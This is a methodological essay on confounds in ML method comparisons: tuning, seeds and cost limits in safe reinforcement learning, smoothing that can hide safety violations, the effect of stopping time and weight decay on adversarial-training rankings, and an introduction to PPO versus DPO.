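On Point Push, the smaller clipping range moves all three methods from well behind FOCOPS to well ahead of it, and they are still about ten points ahead of the best FOCOPS version. On Point Goal, the smaller range closes a small gap. On the arm task (Reacher Reach), it closes most of a large gap, though tuned FOCOPS still leads.

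The cutoff affects this result too. With clipping at 0.1, the three methods had costs of 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9 on Point Push, so only PPOLag would count as safe.

PPOPID scored low in the main comparison, which used a PPO clipping range of 0.3. Stooke and colleagues, who invented PPOPID, used 0.1 in their own experiments and would probably not have chosen 0.3. The low score therefore applies to PID control with a clipping range three times as large as the original.

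Giving every method the same settings would not have solved the problem, because the ranking depends on which settings are chosen. FOCOPS and the three PPO-based methods can all use an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Without the bonus, FOCOPS scored 53.5 on Point Push and the PPO-based methods scored between 4.0 and 9.8. With an entropy coefficient of 0.02 for all four methods, FOCOPS fell to 29.3 and the others rose to between 69.7 and 74.5.

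Safety-specific settings mattered less. Raising PPOLag's multiplier learning rate from 3 to 10 to 30 changed its reward on Point Push from 32.1 to 39.4 to 23.7, while its cost stayed within 0.2 of the limit. On the two point-robot tasks, cost stayed close to 25 in most versions of PPOLag, PPOPID and FOCOPS, while reward varied far more. Tuning only the safety-specific settings would have missed the change that reversed the ranking.

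### How far to trust three seeds

The sweeps used three seeds per version. To find out how many seeds were enough, *CRAX* trained all eight methods 20 times on the easiest level of each task. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. It shrank more slowly beyond five seeds, and with ten it was about 5% on the easiest tasks but still 30% on the hardest.

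On two of the three tasks in the sweeps, Point Push and the arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A reader who saw only the three-seed interval could not have known this.

The arm task shows how much such scores can vary. With default settings and 500 million steps, P3O scored 31.4 in the three-seed sweep and 98.6 in the ten-seed comparison. PPOLag scored 56.8 and 100.2, and FOCOPS 120.7 and 149.4. Every method in both experiments scored lower in the sweep on this task, so the scores may also have been measured differently.

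However, chance is unlikely to explain the clipping result on Point Push, because all three methods improved greatly and the intermediate setting of 0.2 also raised their scores, to between 66.7 and 75.3. The ten-point lead over tuned FOCOPS is less certain. Both scores are the best of several three-seed averages, and picking the best favors lucky runs. Nobody reran the chosen versions on fresh seeds.

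### Gradient ascent and PID at two cost limits

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the cost limit changes the ranking. They used OmniSafe on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost. They then compared gradient ascent, PID and the best fixed multiplier at two cost limits. With ten seeds per configuration, they ran $8 \times (25 + 3 \times 2) \times 10 = 2{,}480$ training runs of 35 million steps each.

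Even with the gradient-scaling correction, the best fixed multiplier varied from 0.07 to 7.95 across tasks and cost limits. The shape of the trade-off between reward and cost also varied by task. On PointCircle, where the agent circles inside a boundary, reward fell steeply when the cost limit was lowered below about 20 but barely rose when the limit was raised above that. On a button-pressing task, the trade-off was nearly linear.

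On PointCircle, the leader changed with the limit (the figures after ± are standard deviations):

| Cost limit | Gradient ascent, reward | PID, reward | Gradient ascent, cost | PID, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.43 ± 5.25 | 41.30 ± 5.06 | 9.61 ± 2.43 | 4.10 ± 4.02 |
| 25 | 41.80 ± 10.25 | 46.10 ± 0.96 | 19.94 ± 7.73 | 23.37 ± 6.63 |

Neither gap in reward is statistically significant. Welch's test gives a $t$ of about 0.5 at the limit of 10 and 1.3 at 25, and significance would require more than 2. The change in the gap between the two limits isn't significant either ($t$ is about 1.4). If the true averages and standard deviations matched these estimates, detecting the larger gap 80% of the time would take about 45 seeds per method, and detecting the smaller one would take about 330.

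Gradient ascent's average reward fell slightly when the cost limit rose from 10 to 25. Every policy allowed at 10 is also allowed at 25, so the best achievable reward can't have fallen. The large standard deviation at 25 suggests that a few runs went badly.

Spoor and colleagues conclude that neither update rule is consistently best. As in *CRAX*, several of the changes in winner occur because a method narrowly meets or misses the cost limit. On the block-pushing task with a limit of 10, PID earned more than three times the reward of gradient ascent (1.98 v. 0.59) but failed with a cost of 10.68. With a limit of 25, gradient ascent failed with a cost of 25.35.

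PID's violation on PointGoal with a limit of 10 is far too large to be chance. Its cost was 27.47 ± 2.13, while gradient ascent met the limit at 9.06. PID's reward was also much higher, at 22.34 compared with 6.62, as one would expect when the limit barely constrains the agent.

PID's low gains probably explain this better than the PID rule does. Spoor and colleagues tested a single configuration, with $K_P$ and $K_I$ at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Gradient ascent had a learning rate of 0.035, which by the paper's formulas is 350 times PID's integral gain. Over the roughly 1,750 updates in training, costs that stayed 17.5 above the limit would raise PID's multiplier by only about 3.1, and the best fixed multiplier for this task and limit was 4.67. The controller may therefore have been too slow for a strict limit. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, which are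 thousands of times higher, though part of that difference may come from how each program scales costs. Spoor and colleagues say their configuration is the one most commonly used in practice, and that trying others would give a better picture of PID.

This experiment deliberately changes the cost limit, but some of the effect may come from tuning. Gains that suit a limit of 25 can be too low for a limit of 10, so a method tuned only at 25 and tested at both may appear better suited to looser limits.

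### Whether the cost limit is a confound

A cost limit that all methods share is part of the problem on which they are compared. Someone whose robot can tolerate 25 minor contacts per episode wants to know which method earns the most reward at a limit of 25, and that answer is still correct if another method wins at 10. The limit becomes a confound when the methods face different limits, for instance if a paper copies a baseline's score from a study that used a stricter one. Researchers can also bias a comparison by trying several limits and reporting only the one where their method wins.

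The more common problem is that claims go beyond what was tested. Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with its baselines only at a limit of 25. They also trained CSPO at several other limits on one task, which shows that it adapts to them but not whether it would still beat the baselines. Likewise, *CRAX* tested limits of 15 and 35 only with PPOLag. Tightening the limit by ten reduced reward much more than loosening it by ten increased it.

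Using the same cost limit for every task doesn't make the tests equally strict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tried a limit of 20 on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On the block-pushing and button-pressing tasks, the rewards of all four methods fell to near zero, between −2.73 and 2.62, so the comparison could hardly distinguish them. The paper uses this result to defend setting a separate limit for each task. Separate limits are reasonable, but they give experimenters another choice that could favour their own method, unless they fix the limits before seeing the scores.

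An extreme cost limit can also change which kind of method works. In their 2022 comparison, Zhang and colleagues set the limit to zero on a task where a cart has to balance a pole. CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian all failed to improve and still had costs above zero. The paper's own method, which applies a constraint in every state instead of to the episode's total cost, learned the task with no cost. A ranking made at a limit of 25 would be little help to someone who can't accept any violations.

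Results at several limits can also reveal training problems. *OmniPiano* (2026) trains simulated robot hands to play the piano while limiting the power they use. It tests two algorithms, CPO and CUP, trained at four limits from 4.32 to 144 with three seeds each. CPO played less accurately at the two strictest limits, as expected, but CUP was least accurate at the loosest one. Since a looser limit rules out fewer policies, CUP's result must come from chance or from how it was trained.

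Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three cost limits, with at least one where the trade-off is steep and one where it is flat. They suggest 20 and 150 for PointCircle, 15 and 40 for PointGoal, and 5 and 400 for most of the running tasks. The usual limit of 25 isn't on their list for any task. Adding a second limit doubles the computing, so the CSPO comparison would need 1,080 runs instead of 540.

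## How smoothing hides safety violations

Even when two methods share the same code, tuning budget and cost limit, researchers have to turn thousands of noisy episodes into a curve and a score. They usually average the episodes, and the average can stay below the cost limit while the cost of some episodes goes far above it.

### Averaging away a spike

A moving average replaces each point on a curve with the mean of $k$ neighbouring points. As with an average over seeds, this reduces independent noise with a standard deviation of $s$ to $s/\sqrt{k}$. An exponential moving average instead mixes each new point $x_t$ with the previous average, using a smoothing weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

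$$m_t = w\,m_{t-1} + (1-w)\,x_t, \qquad \text{remaining noise} = s\sqrt{\frac{1-w}{1+w}}$$

A smoothing weight of 0.9 cuts independent noise to 23% of its original size, about as much as a 19-point moving average. A weight of 0.95 cuts it to 16%, like a 39-point average.

Smoothing also makes real violations look smaller. Suppose an agent's cost is 20 per episode, the limit is 25, and the cost rises to 100 for a single epoch (one round of collecting experience and updating the policy). With a smoothing weight of 0.9, the plotted cost peaks at $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 100 = 28$ and is above the limit for five epochs, so a short, severe violation looks like a longer, mild one. With a weight of 0.95, the peak is 24, so the plot shows no violation.

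The plotted height can also depend on when the spike happens. Weights & Biases' *Smooth line plots*, a help page for a service that tracks training runs, gives the code for the service's exponential average, which corrects for starting at zero by giving new points extra weight early on. With a smoothing weight of 0.95, the same spike would peak at 30 in the tenth epoch and at 24 in the hundredth. The service's default option also adjusts for how closely the points are spaced. If a run is logged ten times as often, the same setting averages over about ten times as many points, and a one-point spike shrinks accordingly.

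A method with rare, large violations can therefore look as safe as a steady one. Suppose one method has a cost of 24 in every epoch, while another has a cost of 20 except in every twentieth epoch, when its cost is 100. After a 20-epoch moving average, both curves are flat at 24. Averaging over episodes from one policy estimates the cost that the limit applies to, but averaging over epochs mixes different policies. In this example, it hides the fact that one policy in 20 had a cost of four times the limit.

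### The averages built into the code

A researcher who plots the logged costs without smoothing may still be plotting an average. OmniSafe (2023) logs the mean cost of the last 50 episodes, including episodes from earlier epochs. The library's benchmark uses epochs of 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, so the window covers two and a half epochs. The spike to 100 would appear in the log as 52, 52 and 36 over three epochs. Shorter benchmark runs use 2,048 steps per epoch, enough for only two full-length episodes. The window then covers 25 epochs, and the logged cost would never rise above 23.2. The logger can also record minimum and maximum values, but OmniSafe leaves that option off for cost.

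The window affects training as well as the graph, because OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian code updates the multiplier from the same 50-episode mean. In the earlier toy example, with a multiplier learning rate of 0.05 and no averaging, the agent's cost fell from 65 to 15 and would later have rebounded to 27.5. With a 50-episode mean and 20 episodes per epoch, it falls to about 3 and rebounds to about 41. The mean lags behind the cost, so the multiplier keeps rising for too long after the cost drops and keeps falling for too long after it climbs again.

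SafePO's documentation describes updating the multiplier every epoch from the cost of the "current episodes" and doesn't specify a window. If SafePO uses only costs from the latest epoch, its PPO-Lagrangian reacts to violations faster than OmniSafe's, which may explain some of the difference between the two libraries' scores.

General-purpose libraries average their logs too. A reply in *Constant episode_reward_mean over training, even setting horizon parameter*, a thread on the forum for the RLlib library, explains that the logged reward is the mean of the last 100 completed episodes, a number users can change. Another thread, *Change the episode metrics as the timeframe is a bit vague?*, points out that RLlib's logged minimum and maximum also come from a limited window. If more episodes finish than the window holds, the earliest ones drop out, and the worst episode may be among them. Stable-Baselines3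 has a similar window setting for reward, as does the logger in MASA, a safe reinforcement learning library. Two papers could therefore both plot "unsmoothed" results that were averaged over very different stretches of training.

### Narrow bands and missing runs

Training curves usually have a shaded band showing how much the runs differ. OmniSafe's plotting tool can smooth each run with a moving average before calculating the band, though this option is off by default. When it is on, the band shows how much the smoothed runs differ, which can be far less than the variation in the original costs.

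Suppose the long-run average costs of different seeds have a standard deviation of 3, and independent noise from epoch to epoch has a standard deviation of 10. The two combine to a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 10^2} = 10.4$. After a 25-epoch moving average, it becomes:

$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{10^2}{25}} = 3.6$$

If the average cost is 20, the smoothed band runs from 16.4 to 23.6, which is entirely below the limit of 25. But if the costs follow a bell curve, about 32% of the original points lie above the limit. The band correctly describes the smoothed runs and misleads only readers who mistake it for the range of costs in individual epochs.

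Averaging over seeds can hide a run that is unsafe throughout. If four runs each have a safety cost of 15 and a fifth has a cost of 60, the average is 24. The method would count as safe in a results table, and only the standard deviation of 20 would hint at the unsafe run.

Published tables contain similar warnings. On a task where a simulated car has to reach goals, OmniSafe reports a cost of 21.72 ± 32.06 for PPO-Lagrangian. On a harder task with a point robot, a method called PPOSimmerPID has a cost of 12.36 ± 43.39. Costs can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that a few measurements were very high. For a set of non-negative numbers with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the largest must be at least:

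$$m + \frac{s^2}{m}$$

For PPOSimmerPID, this comes to about 165, or a little over 150 after allowing for a small sample. At least one measurement was therefore about six times the limit, although the average was half the limit. The figures don't show whether the high costs came from one bad seed or from occasional bad episodes in several runs.

### Choosing the reported point

Taking scores from a different point in training can change which method wins. The invented numbers below show the last five epochs of a 100-epoch run for two methods, with cost in brackets and a cost limit of 25.

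| Invented example | Method A, reward (cost) | Method B, reward (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 96 | 30 (20) | 26 (20) |
| Epoch 97 | 31 (21) | 27 (21) |
| Epoch 98 | 38 (19) | 27 (20) |
| Epoch 99 | 29 (44) | 29 (21) |
| Epoch 100 | 24 (20) | 28 (22) |
| **Last epoch** | 24 (20) | **28 (22)** |
| **Best epoch within the limit** | **38 (19)** | 29 (21) |
| **Average of the final 5%** | **30.4 (24.8)** | 27.4 (20.8) |

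Method B wins on the last epoch, and Method A wins on the other two measures. Method A also counts as safe under all three measures, despite its cost of 44 in epoch 99. A would lead by ten points in a paper that reported A's best epoch and B's last epoch, but B would lead by four if the paper reported the last epoch for both.

Reporting the best epoch favours methods with unstable scores. If the scores from 100 epochs follow a bell curve, the best is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A method whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 gains about ten points, and one with a standard deviation of 1 gains 2.5. The Atari comparison of CURL and DER had this kind of scoring mismatch, and CURL's lead disappeared when both methods were scored the same way. Keeping the best saved version can be a legitimate form of early stopping, but its score should come from new test episodes.

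Even "final cost" can have different meanings. A comment in OmniSafe's training code describes the cost returned at the end of training as the average "in final epoch", but the code returns the 50-episode mean, which can include earlier epochs. All of those episodes took place before the last policy update. *CRAX* tests the finished policy on 128 episodes, which gives a better estimate of its behavior after training but doesn't measure violations during training.

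### Measuring safety over the whole of training

Ray and colleagues addressed this in their 2019 Safety Gym study by reporting the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{total cost}}{\text{total steps}}$$

A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. The cost rate includes every violation, however early, and a researcher can't improve it by choosing a convenient stopping point. But it is still an average, so the steady method and the method with a spike every 20 epochs both have a cost rate of 0.024.

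Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure of how long violations last. For each episode $\tau$, they find the longest unbroken run of costly steps, $d_\tau$, and divide it by the episode's length, $l_\tau$. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes $D$:

$$\text{MCC}_D = \max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}$$

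The final measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), averages these values over batches. Eckel and colleagues calculate it separately for each third of training and can restrict it to the worst batches. A value of 0.5 means that the agent's longest continuous violation typically lasted half an episode.

One study tested five algorithms on a small task in which the agent tries to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden area. On the hardest version, WCSAC, which constrains the average of the worst outcomes, and CPO both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, CPO had a lower EMCC, which measures how long violations last, at 0.20 compared with 0.50 for WCSAC. In tests after training, WCSAC was safer, with an average cost of 0.01 compared with 8.28 for CPO. The limit was 5.

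These results come from only three seeds. Each CPO batch also had ten episodes, while each WCSAC batch had one. Taking the maximum of ten episodes tends to raise CPO's value, so the difference in batch size probably doesn't explain CPO's better result.

An unsafe policy can also get a good EMCC score. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden area towards the centre. Because its violations were short, it had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training (0.19), but its final cost was 9, well over the limit. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve.

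Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot that falls over after 20 steps can't exceed a cost limit of 25, even if every step was unsafe. Early in training on a task with a one-legged hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost curve than SAC-LB, an algorithm that uses a barrier function to discourage violations. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were much shorter, and its EMCC was higher (0.85 vs. 0.76).

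*CRAX* uses a third measure, cumulative violation, which counts only the cost above the limit:

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\,dt$$

Here $\hat{C}(t)$ is the episode cost measured after $t$ training steps, $d$ is the limit, and $T_0$ and $T_1$ mark the start and end of training. A value of 0.5 means that the average excess over training was half the limit. The steady method from the earlier example scores 0. The method with a spike every 20 epochs scores $75/(20 \times 25) = 0.15$, because low costs in other epochs can't cancel the excess. The measure detects these spikes only if researchers calculate the excess before smoothing. If they applied a 20-epoch moving average first, both methods would score 0.

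*CRAX* reports cumulative violation for four methods on the easiest level of its eight tasks. P3O won the most tasks on final scores but had the most violation on all but one task. On a task where a humanoid has to stay under a speed limit, all four methods ended training within the limit, but only FOCOPS stayed below it throughout, and it barely learned the task. PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version exceeded the limit during training, as did P3O, whose average excess was larger than the limit itself. The PID version was designed to violate less than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian, and it did so on every task where either method had violations.

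These violations matter more when the agent learns in the real world than in simulation. A simulated humanoid that runs too fast harms nobody, and a company that trains entirely in simulation may care only about the finished policy. A robot learning in a warehouse could hurt someone or damage something with each violation.

### The case for smoothing

Reinforcement learning curves can be too jagged to read, especially when a graph shows several methods. rlberry, a research library, recommends smoothing when random variation obscures a curve, and Weights & Biases presents it as a way to see the underlying trend.

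Some spikes in an unsmoothed cost curve are sampling noise, and smoothing gives a better estimate of a slowly changing average. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 32, the average of 20 episodes has a standard deviation of about 7. A policy with a true average cost of 21.7 would then appear to break a limit of 25 in about a third of epochs, even though it meets the constraint. Testing one saved policy on more episodes can distinguish noise from a real violation and, unlike smoothing, doesn't mix results from different policies.

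None of the published comparisons described so far reversed because of smoothing alone. The arithmetic shows that such a reversal is possible, but not how often it happens. Readers would also find it hard to detect one from a published graph, since they would need the original costs.

Plotting the raw data beneath the smoothed line keeps the trend readable without hiding the spikes. Weights & Biases does this by default, showing the raw data as a faint line that users can turn off. But if the library averages values before logging them, the faint line will hide violations too, so researchers need to save the cost of every episode.

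A paper can also report the worst seed, the highest cost in any epoch and the share of epochs above the limit. The highest cost tends to rise with the number of epochs and seeds because there are more chances for an extreme value. Comparing worst cases is therefore fair only if both methods have the same number of runs, epochs and test episodes.

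## How stopping time and weight decay changed rankings in adversarial training

A faint pattern designed to mislead an image classifier can make it fail on a picture that looks normal to people. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the classifier on altered images. Researchers measure the defense by robust accuracy, the share of test images the classifier still gets right under attack. In 2019 a method called TRADES appeared to beat standard adversarial training by almost ten points. Most of that lead came from differences in when training stopped and in a setting called weight decay.

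### Standard adversarial training and TRADES

The standard method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It looks for the network weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ is high when the network $f_\theta$ gives the correct label a low probability. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to every colour value in the image and is usually 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Finding the worst change exactly is too hard, so the program approximates it by projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random change, it repeatedly moves every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts off anything beyond the limit:

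$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_\delta\, \ell),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\big)$$

A typical program takes ten steps of size 2 for each image. Researchers also use PGD to test the finished network, and "PGD-10" means a test with ten steps. A stronger attack might succeed on more images, so these scores can only overstate robust accuracy. Many papers therefore add AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed.

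Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a classifier's errors under attack into two kinds. It gets some images wrong even without an attack, and it gets others right but only narrowly, so that a permitted change can tip them into the wrong class. TRADES has one term for each:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{|\delta| \le \epsilon} D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i + \delta)\big)\Big]$$

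The second term penalizes the network for changing its prediction when the image changes slightly. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In one test, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6% and reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 87.0% to 81.7%.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for the standard method. The 47.0% came from the 2017 paper's model, which another team had trained with its own code and settings.

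### Stopping at the peak

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the standard method on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), cutting the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while performance on the training images kept improving. Ordinary classifiers seldom get worse this way, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could. The same decline appeared on three other datasets:

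| Dataset | Peak robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The TRADES code cut the learning rate at epoch 75 and stopped training at epoch 76, when robust accuracy was close to its peak. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for the standard method's full schedule, its robust accuracy declined, as the standard method's did.

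| CIFAR-10 | Standard method | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 56.8% | 55.9% |
| End of training | 48.6% | 49.4% |

The two methods score within a point of each other in both rows, but TRADES at its peak scores 7.3 points higher than the standard method at the end of training. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, the standard method peaked at 57.7%, slightly above the published score for TRADES. Rice and colleagues say they used the same network as Zhang and colleagues, though one paper gives its depth as 28 layers and the other as 34. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains reported for newer algorithms over the standard method.

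These peaks came from checking accuracy on the test images throughout training, so they could be partly luck. To measure how much, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop training a smaller network. Its robust accuracy at that point was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% at its peak on the test images, so luck explains very little of the improvement.

### A fivefold difference in weight decay

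Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that the standard method did better in Rice and colleagues' experiments than in the 2017 paper even without early stopping, so stopping time did not explain the whole improvement. They compared the code and found, among other differences, that Rice and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0005, while TRADES used 0.0002.

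Weight decay pulls every weight $w$ towards zero at each update, which discourages the network from fitting its training images too closely:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The effect of these small decay values accumulates over hundreds of updates per epoch. With the usual CIFAR-10 settings, a weight whose loss gradient stayed at zero would shrink by about 4% per epoch at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 18% at $\lambda = 0.0005$.

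Pang and colleagues listed the training settings of 21 published methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Batch sizes (the number of images per update) ranged from 32 to 256, and training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Only two, TRADES and Rice and colleagues' version of the standard method, stopped training early.

Pang and colleagues then trained the same network with each weight decay, taking every score from the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy:

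| Weight decay | Standard, no attack | Standard, PGD-10 | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% | – |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 53.8% |

Changing only the weight decay moved PGD-10 accuracy by more than seven points. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, so a researcher tuning for it would have had no reason to prefer one value. Networks with a low weight decay also start to overfit sooner, but lowering their learning rate earlier did not remove the difference in PGD-10 accuracy.

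Raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 56.6% to 50.2%, but raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back up to 55.5%.

These effects were large compared with the differences between competing methods. On the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time, the four best published entries that Pang and colleagues list for the usual limit and no extra data were within 0.9 points of each other. Increasing weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 raised the standard method's score by 3.5 points. Two papers using the same method with different weight decays could therefore have reported scores further apart than those of the top four entries.

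In the table, TRADES beats the standard method by 2.2 and 1.6 points when both use the same weight decay, but the standard method at 0.0005 beats TRADES at 0.0002 by 1.3 points. Rice and colleagues compared roughly this last pair when they found a tie, because they ran the TRADES code with its original weight decay. Their study removed the confound from stopping time but left a difference in weight decay that favoured the standard method.

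With a weight decay of 0.0005, TRADES ranked first again, averaging 53.9% over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its advantage over an equally well-tuned standard method is real but small, at one to two points under AutoAttack and less under PGD-10.

### What RobustBench fixes and leaves free

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes as the most widely used benchmark in the field. The leaderboard fixes the test images, how much an attack may change them, and the main attack, AutoAttack. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and also record any lower score from another attack. They exclude models that make random choices, block the gradients that attacks rely on, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because such models can defeat standard attacks without being more robust.

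RobustBench is a good guide to which finished model resists attack best. But because entrants choose everything about training, including the network, weight decay, stopping point and amount of data, it is a poor way to compare training methods.

Each entry names its network and is marked if the model used extra data, which helps readers find similar models. But in 2021 the third-placed CIFAR-10 model had no mark, although it had trained on a million synthetic images. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reports that leading models now train on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, and warns that using so many can blur the distinction between training and test data and inflate the scores.

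### Gains that survive equal settings

Some improvements remain when researchers control the comparison. Extra data is the clearest case. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) lists two leaderboard entries from one team with the same type of network, which scored 57.1% without extra data and 65.9% with it. Rice and colleagues also found that adding 500,000 images raised peak robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%, and it was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. Replacing a small network with a much larger one also helped, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% under Pang and colleagues' default settings. These gains become confounds when researchers credit them to a new training method.

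TRADES also held up in a much larger comparison. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets, using both TRADES and the standard method under three training schemes. Each of the 1,440 combinations had 140 minutes of compute for tuning. The study fixed $\beta$ at 1 so that TRADES would have no extra setting to tune.

Even with equal tuning, the advantage of TRADES over the standard method depended on the network and the training scheme. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The best network averaged 66% accuracy across all datasets and types of image alteration with TRADES, and 53% with the standard method. But the two methods did about equally well on networks built from attention layers, and when training changed only the last layer, the top-ranked model used the standard method.

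The effect of weight averaging is harder to pin down. This technique keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network at the end. Pan and Yao put 19 faster alternatives to the standard method into one codebase, with the same network, data and training schedule, and ran each with three seeds. All 19 used weight averaging. They included the standard method both with and without it:

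| AutoAttack accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| Standard method with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods beat the standard method without averaging, one of them by only a hundredth of a point, but none beat the standard method with averaging. A paper that used the version without averaging as its baseline would therefore wrongly report a gain in robustness. The best fast method did reach 50.1% in less than half the training time, which is useful to anyone short of computing power.

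Averaging may have helped so much partly because the learning-rate schedule was bad for the standard method. Pang and colleagues had obtained 48.5% without averaging, using the same type of network, weight decay and batch size. They cut the learning rate in sudden steps, while Pan and Yao changed it gradually, and Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules lower the peak. Compared with 48.5%, averaging improves the CIFAR-10 result by two points instead of six.

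Recent papers control these settings unevenly. *Robust Alignment* (2026) and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) both use Pang and colleagues' weight decay, batch size and 110-epoch schedule for their main experiments, and the second reports results for both the best and the last epoch. *Generalist++* (2025) trained each baseline with its own public code, which can reintroduce the differences that Pang and colleagues found. *SORA* (2026) states that tuning many of its baselines took at least as long as tuning its own method, which few papers disclose.

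A shared recipe can also be unfair to other methods, because Pang and colleagues developed theirs on the standard one. In their own experiments, networks with certain activation functions (the formulas that transform signals between layers) did much worse at a weight decay of 0.0005 and needed a value ten times smaller.

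## Whether PPO or DPO is better depends on how each was built and tuned

Developers use the algorithms PPO and DPO to make language models more helpful and to stop them from giving harmful answers. Some published studies found PPO better, and others found DPO better. Changing weight decay alone was enough to reorder methods of adversarial training, and a comparison of PPO with DPO involves dozens of settings, most of them PPO's.

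### From preferences to a trained model

Both routes usually start from a model that has already learned from example answers, called the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They also need preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the PPO route, the reward model $r$ learns from these pairs by minimising the loss:

$$L_R = -E\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

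The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so a lead of two points means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. PPO then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ on newly sampled answers to maximise:

$$E\big[r(x, y) - \beta\, h_\theta(x, y)\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x, y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. The second term is the drift penalty, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

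Rafailov and colleagues published DPO in 2023. They used the fact that this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

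$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -E\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)]\big)\big]$$

Unlike PPO, DPO needs no newly sampled answers. Its loss depends only on the difference between the terms for the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall even while both answers become less likely.

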